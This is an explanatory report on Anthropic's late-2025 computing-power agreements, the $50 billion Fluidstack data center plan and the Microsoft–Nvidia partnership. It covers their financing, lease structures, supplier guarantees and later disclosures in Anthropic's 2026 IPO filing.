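# Anthropic's November 2025 agreements with Fluidstack, Microsoft and Nvidia

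## Where Anthropic got its computing power before November 2025

In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic announced two large purchases of computing power within a week. The first was a $50 billion plan for data centers in the United States with Fluidstack, a small cloud company. In the second, Anthropic committed to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's Azure cloud, while Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to invest in Anthropic. Anthropic already had computing power from Amazon and Google, and its main rival, OpenAI, had promised to spend far more.

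Anthropic makes the Claude family of AI models. It sells businesses and developers access through an API, which lets their software send requests to the models. It also sells a programming tool, Claude Code, and subscriptions for individuals. Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021 with safety as one of its core missions (Nolan, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything*, 2025). In September 2025 Anthropic announced that it had raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion. Its run-rate revenue, meaning recent sales projected over a full year, had grown from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to more than $5 billion in August.

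### Compute, gigawatts and what they cost

"Compute" is the industry's word for the chips, buildings and electricity that a company uses to train AI models and run them for customers. During training, many linked chips process enormous amounts of data and adjust the numbers that make up the model. Each new model needs another training run, usually a bigger one. Once a model is finished, every request to Claude occupies chips until the answer is complete, so the need for chips rises with sales. A company without enough compute for training risks falling behind on the quality of its models, and if it runs short of compute for serving requests, it has to ration how much paying customers can use.

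Anthropic disclosed its compute spending only later, in the S-1, the registration statement it filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. Zinner (2026) reports in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that the company spent about twice its revenue on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2025. In the first half of 2026, most of its $8.9 billion compute bill went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers, according to Downing's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The proportions may have been different in 2025, but the later split suggests that customer demand alone does not explain Anthropic's need for chips.

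Companies measure this capacity in gigawatts. One gigawatt, or a billion watts, is about as much electricity as a million US homes use, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), which presents a database that the research group Epoch AI built from satellite images and permits. Electricity is a convenient unit partly because it is in short supply. It also gives a common scale for chips that do different amounts of work, such as Google's and Amazon's, because they all need power.

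A gigawatt is still a rough measure of computing power, because newer chips do more with each watt. Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), a policy post about chip exports, argued that restrictions forced Chinese developers such as DeepSeek to use two to four times as much power as US companies for similar results. A gigawatt can also refer either to the power that reaches the servers or to the power that the whole facility draws, including cooling. Epoch AI estimates that the whole facility draws about 1.3 times as much as the servers.

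The ambiguity affects cost estimates. Epoch AI estimated in early November 2025 that a gigawatt of server power typically cost $44 billion to build, with $30 billion going to computing hardware and $14 billion to everything else, including land, labor and electrical equipment. Its estimate was closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power. The brokerage Bernstein estimated about $35 billion, well under the $50–60 billion that Nvidia had given investors, according to Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Bernstein's analyst, Stacy Rasgon, thought Nvidia was looking ahead to later chips, which will cost more per rack. OpenAI's executives used a figure of about $50 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has now signed $1 trillion worth of AI infrastructure contracts*. These are all construction costs, which a company that rents its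 capacity pays indirectly over years, along with the electricity bill and the owner's profit.

Bernstein's breakdown also helps explain why an AI company might look beyond Nvidia. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips Nvidia sells for AI, made up 39% of the cost of a data center, and Nvidia's gross profit alone made up more than a quarter of the total cost. Racks built around custom chips, which a company designs for a narrower range of work, would cut the total by about 19%. That saving is smaller than Nvidia's gross profit, but it would still exceed $6 billion on a $35 billion site.

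### Amazon and Google

Anthropic rented its computing power from cloud providers, companies that own computers and charge others to use them. The three largest are Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Newer, smaller providers that specialize in AI chips are called "neoclouds" and include Fluidstack and CoreWeave, one of OpenAI's suppliers. The large arrangements Anthropic had announced by October 2025 were with Amazon and Google, and each centered on the provider's own custom chip.

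Amazon, also an investor in Anthropic, was the more important of the two. The companies worked together on Project Rainier, a cluster of Trainium2 chips, which Amazon designs for AI. Amazon's *AWS Trainium2 instances now generally available* (2024) introduced the project that December as a system of hundreds of thousands of chips across several sites, on which Anthropic would train models. Each server has 16 chips, and fast links join four servers into a 64-chip unit that behaves like one large machine. A second network connects these units within and between data centers.

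The cluster went into service in less than a year. Amazon announced the launch on 29 October 2025, according to Reuters' *Amazon launches AI infrastructure project, to power Anthropic's Claude model* (2025). Amazon said nearly half a million Trainium2 chips were in use, providing more than five times the computing power used to train Anthropic's earlier models. Amazon expected Claude to be running on more than a million of the chips by the end of the year, for training and serving combined.

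Amazon gave the project's size in chips, so the figures in gigawatts come from other sources. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the Rainier campus had seven buildings, that Amazon would eventually add 23 more, and that the full campus would exceed 2.2 gigawatts. Epoch AI, which tracks the Indiana site as Anthropic–Amazon New Carlisle, forecast that it would pass one gigawatt of facility power in January 2026. Anthropic's engineers also advised Amazon's chip designers on future versions of Trainium, and by 2026 Amazon said the two teams were in touch almost every day.

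Anthropic had also trained and run models on Google's cloud since the two companies became partners in 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic signs deal with Google Cloud to expand TPU chip capacity*. On 23 October 2025 they announced a much larger deal for TPUs, Google's own AI chips. Google Cloud (2025) described it as access to up to one million TPUs for training and serving Claude, with well over a gigawatt of capacity coming online in 2026. Anthropic put the deal's value at "tens of billions of dollars" in *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and services*.

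"Up to" one million chips is a ceiling, and neither company published a minimum that Anthropic had to buy, a price or the length of the contract. The order of magnitude is at least plausible, since building a little over a gigawatt would cost tens of billions of dollars by any of the estimates above.

Anthropic added that Amazon remained its "primary training partner and cloud provider". It presented its use of three kinds of chip, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Nvidia's GPUs, as a deliberate strategy. Using several kinds of chip is harder because work has to be matched to the hardware that suits it. Anthropic built its own software to distribute jobs among chips and clouds, and wrote in its S-1 that this had taken years of significant investment, as Forlini reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026). The mix meant the company could hold down costs and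 avoid depending on a single supplier. Avoiding that dependence matters more than usual in this market because Amazon and Google also develop AI. Anthropic warned investors in the same filing that its cloud suppliers might "prioritize their own compute needs" over Anthropic's.

### What OpenAI had promised to buy

Every large developer was trying to secure computing capacity in the autumn of 2025. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had together announced plans to spend more than $350 billion on data centers that year, and the rush tightened the supply of AI chips, as DeepLearning.AI's newsletter described in *OpenAI's latest multi-billion dollar chip deal would give it six gigawatts*. OpenAI's plans stood out even among these, with commitments of $1.4 trillion by the end of October against reported revenue of $13 billion a year. When an interviewer raised both figures, its chief executive,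 Sam Altman, replied that revenue was well above $13 billion and growing steeply, and called the spending "a forward bet" that it would keep growing, according to Ma (2025) in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s revenue is ‘well more’ than reports*.

The $1.4 trillion was to pay for about 30 gigawatts, according to *OpenAI's goal*, a machine-written news summary from AllMind AI. The table gives the main parts. The figures for the first four suppliers come from another AllMind AI summary, and those for Microsoft and Amazon come from announcements discussed below.

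| Supplier | What OpenAI was to receive | Money and shares |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 10 gigawatts of GPUs | Nvidia to invest $100 billion in OpenAI |
| Broadcom | 10 gigawatts of custom chips | No figure given |
| AMD | 6 gigawatts of GPUs | OpenAI to acquire 10% of AMD |
| Oracle | 4.5 gigawatts over five years | More than $300 billion |
| Microsoft | Azure cloud services | $250 billion |
| Amazon | Hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips | $38 billion |

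The rows may overlap, because an order for chips and a contract for the building that will house them can cover the same gigawatt. However the overlap is counted, OpenAI's total was much larger than Anthropic's. If the Indiana campus reached its full planned size and Google delivered all it had announced, Anthropic would have a little over three gigawatts, roughly a tenth of OpenAI's total.

Many observers doubted that OpenAI could pay. "OpenAI is in no position to make any of these commitments", the analyst Gil Luria told the *Financial Times*, as quoted by The Decoder. Investors also worried that some of the deals were circular, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI signs $38 billion deal to power AI tools* (2025). OpenAI was not yet profitable, and its backers were supplying infrastructure that it could pay for only if it grew. The best-known form of this arrangement is circular financing,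 in which a supplier invests in a customer that has promised to buy from it, as in the Nvidia row of the table.

Anthropic was much better placed in data centers close to completion than the totals suggest. Epoch AI expected five US sites to reach one gigawatt in 2026, starting with the Indiana campus in January and ending with OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, in July. But it expected Colossus 2, which belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI, to have the highest computing performance of any AI data center that year.

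### The new agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft had backed OpenAI since 2019 and was its only cloud provider until early 2025. On 28 October 2025, the two companies published a new agreement that gave each more independence from the other. OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, was turning its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Microsoft (2025) reported that it held roughly 27% of the new corporation, a stake worth about $135 billion. These figures imply that OpenAI was worth about $500 billion, between two and three times Anthropic's valuation the month before.

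The agreement also confirms the $250 billion that news reports attributed to OpenAI. According to the joint statement, which OpenAI (2025) published as well, OpenAI "has contracted to purchase an incremental $250B of Azure services", on top of its earlier purchases. The statement sets no period for the spending.

In exchange, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, under which OpenAI had to offer it new computing contracts before going to anyone else. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, used this freedom within a week, signing the $38 billion agreement with Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, on 3 November. The two companies aimed to have all the capacity in place before the end of 2026.

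Microsoft also gained the freedom to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, "alone or in partnership with third parties". It kept rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. Azure remains the only cloud through which OpenAI sells API access, except to US national security customers, until an expert panel confirms that OpenAI has reached AGI. The clause on third parties is about developing AGI, and nothing in the statement indicates that Microsoft had previously been barred from renting servers to OpenAI's competitors. The new terms may have made a partnership with Anthropic easier, which would fit the timing, without being a condition for it.

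### Anthropic and Nvidia

Anthropic used Nvidia's GPUs, but the two companies publicly disagreed for much of 2025. The dispute began over the Diffusion Rule, a US regulation due to take effect in May 2025. The rule sorted countries into three tiers and limited how many advanced AI chips each could import. On 30 April Anthropic urged the government to make it stricter. Countries in the middle tier could buy the equivalent of 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without a license, and Anthropic wanted a lower threshold because smugglers could split large orders into small ones. It also asked for more money for enforcement, and wrote that smugglers had hidden processors in prosthetic baby bumps and packed GPUs alongside live lobsters.

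Nvidia replied that American firms should innovate "rather than tell tall tales" and accused Anthropic of trying to manipulate regulators to win in AI, as Nolan reports in *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling ‘tall tales’* (2025). Nvidia had a stake in the argument because tighter controls would reduce its sales abroad. Anthropic answered that national security is "bigger than the interest of any single company".

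The disagreement became more personal in June, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was asked about Amodei's prediction that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years. Huang said he disagreed with "almost everything" Amodei says. Nolan quotes Huang as saying Amodei believes AI is so frightening, expensive and powerful that only Anthropic should build it. Anthropic denied that Amodei had ever claimed this, and pointed to his support for a national transparency standard that would also apply to Anthropic.

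In July, Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* welcomed much of the White House's new AI strategy but still called strict export controls crucial. Anthropic kept using Nvidia's products despite the dispute, and in October it named them as one of the three chip platforms behind Claude.

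## The $50 billion data center plan with Fluidstack

On 12 November 2025 Anthropic (2025) announced "a $50 billion investment in American computing infrastructure". It planned to build data centers with Fluidstack in Texas and New York, with more sites to follow. The sites would open throughout 2026. Anthropic said they were custom built to run its workloads as efficiently as possible.

Anthropic expected the project to create about 800 permanent jobs and 2,400 construction jobs. That is one permanent job for every $62.5 million, which reflects how much of an AI data center's cost goes to chips. Anthropic also cited the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, saying the project would help keep the United States ahead in AI and strengthen its infrastructure. The commercial reason for the project was growing demand. Anthropic had more than 300,000 business customers, and the number paying at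 a rate above $100,000 a year had grown nearly sevenfold in twelve months.

Anthropic did not disclose the data centers' addresses, their capacity in megawatts, the type of chip, the payment schedule or who would own the buildings. *Anthropic says new $50B investment in data centers will create about 800* (O'Brien, 2025) noted that the company also did not say where the electricity would come from. Funding was an even larger gap. *Anthropic to spend $50B on US data center infrastructure* (SiliconANGLE, 2025) reported that Anthropic was unprofitable and had raised about $33.7 billion in its entire history, well short of the planned $50 billion.

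### Fluidstack in 2025

Fluidstack, based in London, seemed an unlikely partner for a project this large. According to SiliconANGLE, Forbes reported that the company had raised only about $25 million, and The Information reported that institutional lenders had given it a credit line of more than $10 billion. Fluidstack rented out clusters of Nvidia chips and wrote the software to manage them. One of its programs sets up a cluster and restarts failed servers, and another monitors for faults and moves work off any server it cannot repair. SiliconANGLE suggested that this software might explain why Anthropic chose Fluidstack over larger neoclouds such as CoreWeave.

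Fluidstack's leases probably better explain why Anthropic chose it. The investment bank TD Cowen found that cloud providers leased more than 7.4 gigawatts of US data center capacity in the third quarter of 2025, more than in all of 2024. O'Brien reported that Fluidstack leased the third-largest amount, behind Oracle and Google but ahead of Meta, Amazon, CoreWeave and Microsoft. Anthropic said it chose Fluidstack for its speed, and a company that already holds leases on sites with power can deliver sooner than one still looking for land.

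### Who builds, borrows and pays rent

Other companies borrowed most of the $50 billion and own most of the assets, and Anthropic promised to pay them over many years. The word "investment" suggests instead that Anthropic would put up the money and own what it bought. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces the arrangement through five sites.

At each site, a developer supplies the land, the power connection and the permits, and manages construction. Some developers, including TeraWulf and Cipher, began as bitcoin miners and already had large grid connections. A company set up for that site alone borrows from institutional investors and owns the finished building. Fluidstack leases the building and starts paying rent as the developer delivers it, and the site company uses the rent to repay its lenders. Anthropic pays Fluidstack for the space and for installing and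 running the equipment. The five site companies have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of capacity, measured as power for the servers.

The chips are financed separately. A company called AI XPV Platform has arranged $34.5 billion of debt to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs, which it leases to Anthropic for five years. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so the debt stays roughly in line with the equipment they could claim after a default. In November 2025, SiliconANGLE had guessed that the sites might use Nvidia chips, because Fluidstack offered those on its website.

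Together, the two sets of loans total $49.7 billion, close to the announced $50 billion. The match may be a coincidence, since the loans exclude any money the developers put in themselves.

Lenders had little reason to trust either tenant to keep paying over a long period. Fluidstack was tiny, and Anthropic had less than $9 billion of annualized revenue when it announced the plan. Google and Broadcom, two larger companies that profit from TPU sales, therefore offered guarantees. Google backs Fluidstack's rent. At TeraWulf's Lake Mariner site in New York, for example, Google can pay missed rent and take over the lease, or make a payment that reduces the site's debt. In return, it received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares. Broadcom, which supplies the TPU systems, backs $30 billion of the chip debt.

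Dina (2026), in *Anthropic is getting a fleet of data centres*, cites a Bloomberg report that Google backs the chip loan as well. Epoch AI gives a more detailed account in which Broadcom backs the loan, so its version is probably more reliable.

The interest rates roughly show how much such support is worth. The largest part of the chip debt, $24 billion with Broadcom's guarantee, pays 5.75%. Another $4.5 billion without the guarantee pays 8.5%. Epoch AI treats the 2.75 percentage point difference as an upper limit on the guarantee's value, because the guaranteed lenders are also repaid first. The Lake Mariner debt pays 7.75% even with Google's support. Epoch AI thinks lenders are pricing in possible construction delays and the limits of the guarantee, which takes effect only when each lease begins.

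*Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports from the S-1 that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, about 1% of the announced $50 billion. By 30 June, Anthropic had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun, up from about $50.2 billion at the end of 2025. These leases start between 2026 and 2028 and cover far more than the Fluidstack sites.

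Anthropic said in its S-1 that its strategy was "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments" (accelerators are AI chips). It explained that demand had consistently exceeded its supply of compute and that it had previously underestimated its needs. The financing for the five sites fits this strategy, covering 1.43 gigawatts of buildings but only a little over a gigawatt of chips.

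### Which sites belong to the plan

Epoch AI's list includes three sites in the two states Anthropic named and two others that could be among the "more sites to come". The table combines Epoch AI's capacity and debt figures with later reports on construction.

| Site | Developer | Server power | Debt | Progress by early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner, New York | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.2 billion | One building open, half of another switched on |
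| Barber Lake, Texas | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.7 billion | Halls due to open by the end of the year |
| Abernathy, Texas | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 MW | $1.3 billion | Opening not confirmed |
| River Bend, Louisiana | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.3 billion | Due in the second quarter of 2027 |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack | 430 MW | $5.7 billion | Opening not confirmed |

Anthropic's use of the Louisiana site is better confirmed than its use of the others. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic's head of compute, James Bradbury, attended the launch there in October 2026. Fluidstack will lease and operate the campus, and Anthropic will supply the TPUs.

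The link to the Texas and New York sites is a strong inference. TeraWulf had already disclosed that it was working with Fluidstack on Google-backed projects in both states, but it declined to comment when Anthropic announced the plan. TeraWulf's contracts at Lake Mariner are with Fluidstack, but Epoch AI identifies all three sites as Anthropic's. ServerNews' *Anthropic потратит $19 млрд на аренду у TeraWulf ЦОД Jusitified Data* (2026) reports that Anthropic's TPUs are going into TeraWulf and Cipher data centers that Fluidstack will run.

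If the inference is right, Anthropic was announcing both new projects and its role as the user of projects already under way. TeraWulf (2025) reported that Fluidstack had signed three ten-year leases at Lake Mariner in August 2025, worth about $6.7 billion, with Google's backing. TeraWulf and Fluidstack formed the Abernathy joint venture in October.

Griffin (2026) reports in *What TeraWulf (WULF) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* that CB3, a building at TeraWulf's Lake Mariner campus, began earning rent from Fluidstack on 13 July 2026. Of the 102 megawatts earning rent at the campus in the third quarter, TeraWulf had leased 60 to another customer, Core42, which leaves about 42 for Fluidstack. By early November, equipment was running in two of the four halls of the next building, CB4, but Fluidstack had not yet started paying rent on them. TeraWulf expected to finish CB4 by the end of December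 and a third building, CB5, by the end of March 2027.

Cipher extended the lease at Barber Lake to 20 years, which raised the lease's value to $9.1 billion, according to NewsBTC's *Cipher Digital Starts Booking HPC Lease Revenue as $9.1B Contract Takes Shape* (2026). Cipher's first rent from high-performance computing came from a different site, Black Pearl.

If CB4's halls are equal in size, about 126 megawatts were running at Lake Mariner, a sixth of the 753 megawatts planned across the three Texas and New York sites. The share is higher if Abernathy or any hall at Barber Lake had opened by then. Anthropic said in the S-1 that its first directly leased data center had begun operating in 2026, and it named a Fluidstack subsidiary as a provider of development and operations. CB3 fits that description, but another site might too. At least some of the capacity therefore came online in 2026,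 in line with the promise that sites would open throughout the year, but a substantial part of Lake Mariner was delayed until 2027.

### Leasing without Fluidstack

Anthropic calls this approach to obtaining compute Anthropic Direct. It leases the chips itself and places them in dedicated buildings that other companies operate for it. In 2026 it also began dealing directly with developers. *Anthropic turns to Google to back massive data center push* describes more than a dozen preliminary agreements for US data centers totaling more than a gigawatt of capacity.

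The largest lease to emerge was in Hawesville, Kentucky, where TeraWulf is turning a former aluminum plant into a campus with 401 megawatts of server power. Anthropic leased it for 20 years for about $19 billion in total, according to TeraWulf (2026) and ServerNews. At about the same time, TeraWulf agreed to sell its share of the Abernathy venture to investors led by Fluidstack for around $530 million. It said it wanted to concentrate on sites it owns and controls.

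Dealing directly with TeraWulf did not obviously lower the rent. The Kentucky rent averages about $2.4 million per megawatt a year, compared with about $2.2 million under Fluidstack's 20-year lease at Barber Lake. Any saving would have to come from the margin Fluidstack no longer earns. TeraWulf expects to deliver the Kentucky campus in phases between late 2027 and the second quarter of 2028.

Google also continued its support. Once the Kentucky lease begins, Google will protect the lenders if Anthropic defaults, either by taking over the lease or by paying down debt. Griffin reports that Anthropic can be charged for this protection, which ends if Anthropic earns certain investment-grade credit ratings.

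Anthropic gained another data center developer in August 2026, when the Australian asset manager Macquarie and GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, set up Theseus Infrastructure to develop sites for Anthropic alone. Funds managed by Macquarie will own Theseus jointly with GIC and, together with GIC, provide most of the equity for each project. Theseus will tailor the data centers to Anthropic's needs and lease them to it on long contracts. The partners gave no budget, capacity, locations or dates, as Dina points out, so the venture's size is unknown.

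Electricity may be the main exception to Anthropic's habit of renting. In September, Anthropic agreed to pay $3.4 billion for gas-fired generators with a capacity of 1.7 gigawatts, according to a *Financial Times* report summarized in *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators for its data centres, FT reports* (Stan, 2026). The newspaper relied on one person with knowledge of the deal, and both companies declined to comment.

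A Texas supplier, OnePWR, had ordered the generators from Caterpillar about two years earlier but needed money to complete the purchase. Anthropic first planned to buy electricity from OnePWR, then took over the orders and the installation work. If the report is correct, this purchase cost about seven times as much as all the property and equipment Anthropic bought in the first half of the year. It is unknown where Anthropic will use the generators.

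Fluidstack grew too, even as Anthropic signed leases without it. In July 2026, Fluidstack raised $830 million at a $7.5 billion valuation, according to ServerNews' *Партнёр Anthropic — компания Fluidstack привлекла $830 млн с оценкой $7,5 млрд* (2026). It hopes to build very large data centers in about six months instead of several years by assembling them from factory-made modules, with robots doing some of the welding and painting.

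### What Anthropic gained and what it risked

A company that rents from a cloud provider gets the provider's buildings and, often, its chips. With its own leases, Anthropic can specify the building and choose the hardware later from Google, Amazon, Nvidia or AMD. It also reveals less to its competitors. Forlini reports that Anthropic warned in its S-1 that cloud providers could "gain insight" into its business and compute needs. Anthropic also expects direct leasing to bring "long-term economic advantages".

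Anthropic has reduced its reliance on Google's cloud, but it still depends on Google, which designed the TPUs at the five sites and backs the rent on the buildings.

Parekh cites estimates that opening the 245-megawatt Louisiana site one month early could bring in an extra $1.3 billion in revenue, compared with about $200 million to lease the chips from a cloud provider. The calculation assumes that every chip serves paying customers, but Anthropic uses most of its compute for research and development, so the immediate gain would probably be much smaller.

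In exchange, Anthropic took on obligations that will outlast its equipment. Its leases on Broadcom chips run for five years, while some of its agreements for power and dedicated data centers run for 20, with payments that rise every year. Some require Anthropic to pay for compute even if it doesn't use it, and to cover fuel costs without a cap. It has guaranteed up to $500 million of another data center company's power purchases and has promised to cover any increases its data centers cause in consumers' electricity prices, as Global Data Center Hub reports. A cloud provider would normally manage many of these costs and recover them through its prices.

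Anthropic's income is less certain than its rent. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, so a fall in demand would quickly reduce its margins. The guarantees from Google and Broadcom would do little to help Anthropic, because they protect the lenders. If Anthropic stopped paying rent in Kentucky, Google could take over the lease and Anthropic could lose the capacity to a competitor.

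## The Microsoft and Nvidia partnership and the competition for computing power

On 18 November 2025, six days after the Fluidstack announcement, Anthropic announced its first large purchase from Microsoft, the last of the three big cloud providers to sign such a deal with it. Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of Azure computing capacity and to contract for "up to one gigawatt" more (Anthropic, 2025). The hardware would be Nvidia's Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems. Grace Blackwell was already on the market, and Nvidia expected to launch Vera Rubin in the second half of 2026, according to CRN's *Amazon-Backed Anthropic Inks Microsoft, Nvidia Deals*. The companies did not announce a start date, a contract length or a price for the additional capacity.

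Anthropic and Nvidia also agreed to work together on engineering for the first time. They would make Claude run faster and more cheaply on Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia would adapt future designs to Anthropic's workloads. Anthropic already had a similar arrangement with Amazon for the Trainium chips.

Under the partnership, customers of Microsoft Foundry, a service that lets businesses build AI models into their own software, got access to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Microsoft also promised to keep offering Claude in its Copilot assistants, including the programming tool GitHub Copilot. Nvidia would invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion, in return for shares in the company.

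Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia published almost the same text, but only Anthropic's version ended with the statement that Amazon "remains Anthropic's primary cloud provider and training partner". Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by then.

### How the gigawatt relates to the $30 billion

The announcement mentions a gigawatt twice. Anthropic would buy $30 billion of Azure capacity and contract for "additional" capacity of up to one gigawatt. The next paragraph describes a "compute commitment" that would "initially be up to one gigawatt" on Nvidia systems. Reporters disagreed about whether these were the same gigawatt. Axios' *Anthropic lands $15 billion investment from Microsoft, Nvidia* and RTTNews' *Microsoft And Nvidia Deals Push Anthropic Toward A $350 Bln Valuation* (2025) counted up to a gigawatt from Azure and a similar amount on Nvidia's chips. *Microsoft and Anthropic Form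 Alliance* described a single extra block of Nvidia hardware at an undisclosed price.

The two sentences are more naturally read as describing the same gigawatt, since Azure would run Claude on Nvidia hardware. The word "additional" and the cost of construction both suggest that this gigawatt comes on top of the $30 billion. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of server power costs $44 billion to build, including $30 billion for the computing hardware alone, so $30 billion in rent would be unlikely to pay for all of it. On this reading, Anthropic committed to spending $30 billion and set a ceiling on what it might buy later.

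### The investments and the $350 billion valuation

None of the companies published a valuation of Anthropic. The widely quoted figure of $350 billion came from the press. Semafor's *Anthropic, Microsoft, Nvidia expand funding wheel* (2025) attributed it to CNBC, and RTTNews cited a source close to the deal who put the value "in the range of" $350 billion while the terms were still being settled. That figure was nearly double Anthropic's valuation of $183 billion two months earlier.

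Microsoft and Nvidia were to invest as part of Anthropic's next funding round, according to an anonymous source in Bloomberg's *Microsoft, Nvidia to Invest Up to $15 Billion in Anthropic* (2025). That round closed on 12 February 2026. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Finalizes $30 Billion Funding at $380 Billion Value* (2026) reported that Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, including the new money. Excluding it, the valuation was $350 billion, which matches the November reports.

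Nvidia and Microsoft both took part in the round, so at least some of the promised investment arrived, but this does not show how much. If they invested the full $15 billion, they supplied half of the round. Nvidia may have added to its stake later. In September, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Nvidia may put $10bn into Anthropic's IPO* that the company was considering another investment when Anthropic went public.

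### What Anthropic owes Microsoft

Anthropic's commitment to Microsoft in the S-1 is about 50% larger than the one it announced. Zinner reports that Anthropic must spend at least $44.9 billion with Microsoft through May 2033 "regardless of actual usage". Sean (2026) gives the same minimum in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, which describes the amended filing of 2 November 2026, but says the period runs from November 2026 to June 2033.

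Sean dates the contract to November 2025, so the extra $14.9 billion may pay for part of the additional gigawatt. Anthropic could also have enlarged the order later.

Anthropic can leave the contract only if Microsoft seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach, so it would remain bound even if demand for Claude fell. It can also cancel individual blocks of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. This right could matter because Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from other companies was arriving later than planned.

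### The circular financing objection

Critics saw the partnership as another case of suppliers paying their own customers. Semafor called it the latest in a web of deals in which AI companies pass money around "in ways that may appear as value creation". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of the partners, "We're increasingly going to be customers of each other."

Such deals may make demand look stronger than it is. A supplier that invests in a customer gets some of the money back as sales, and investors may mistake those sales for evidence of outside demand. Microsoft would also lose both its investment and a large customer if Anthropic failed. Semafor quoted Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who saw "elements of irrationality" in the AI boom and expected a collapse to hurt every company.

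The objection holds only in part, because Microsoft and Nvidia would invest at most $15 billion, while Anthropic would spend at least $30 billion. Their investment could cover no more than half of the purchase, or a third of the $44.9 billion in the S-1, and Anthropic has to find the rest elsewhere. Microsoft's $5 billion alone would cover a ninth of the $44.9 billion.

Nvidia's position is more circular than Microsoft's. Anthropic pays Microsoft, which buys systems from Nvidia. If Microsoft spent all $30 billion on data centers and its costs followed Bernstein's breakdown, about $11.7 billion would go to GPUs. Nvidia would recover slightly more in sales than it had invested and still own its shares in Anthropic, although it would have to pay to make the chips. Microsoft also has to pay for electricity and will want a profit, so the real amount spent on GPUs is probably lower.

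In 2026 Anthropic made larger arrangements of this kind with its other suppliers. Google bought about $10 billion of shares under a March agreement and offered up to $20 billion more, subject to conditions that include revenue targets. Amazon bought about $5 billion in April and offered up to $15 billion more, in $5 billion steps that become available as Anthropic reaches computing-capacity milestones. Broadcom offered up to $42 billion in financing, according to Forlini. Zinner describes its credit line as specifically for rent on equipment that Broadcom leases to Anthropic.

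The suppliers also profit if Anthropic's value rises. Amazon had invested $18 billion by October 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option*, 2026). It valued its stake at $190.4 billion in June (Bishop, *Who’s getting Anthropic’s compute spending?*, 2026). That paper gain is larger than the $110 billion minimum Anthropic has promised to spend on Amazon's cloud.

### Whether customers pay the bills

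The main reply to the critics is that Anthropic's customers pay for its computing power. The 2026 results largely support this, at least for its computing bills so far. The table combines first-half figures from Zinner, second-quarter figures from Forlini and third-quarter figures from Sean with operating results from Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

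| Period in 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Cost per dollar of revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | $16.3 billion | $8.9 billion | 55 cents | $693 million loss |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 48 cents | $974 million profit |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 58 cents | $567 million loss |

Revenue was well above the cost of compute in each period, unlike in the first half of 2025. (Kahn gives $9.7 billion for research computing alone in the first half of 2026, but this is more than the total cost of compute, so it probably includes other research costs.) The third-quarter loss included a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for a donation-matching program. Without it, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

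Some of this revenue depends on the same suppliers. Microsoft, Google and Amazon all buy Claude for their own use or products, and the cloud companies' marketplaces brought in 48% of revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. Businesses that buy Claude through a marketplace are still real customers, so Anthropic depends on the suppliers mostly as sales channels. The suppliers' own purchases are closer to what the critics describe.

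Future bills will be harder to cover. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026. At the third quarter's pace, Anthropic would earn about $68 billion in a year, which would not cover those commitments even if it had no other expenses. It needs to keep growing or draw on its cash and short-term investments, which totaled $131.9 billion at the end of September and came largely from selling shares.

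Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 then raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). That is more than five times what Microsoft and Nvidia had promised to invest a year earlier, though the two suppliers may have bought some of the shares. By late 2026, the money promised in November 2025 was a small part of what was available to pay Anthropic's bills.

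### The effect on rivals and suppliers

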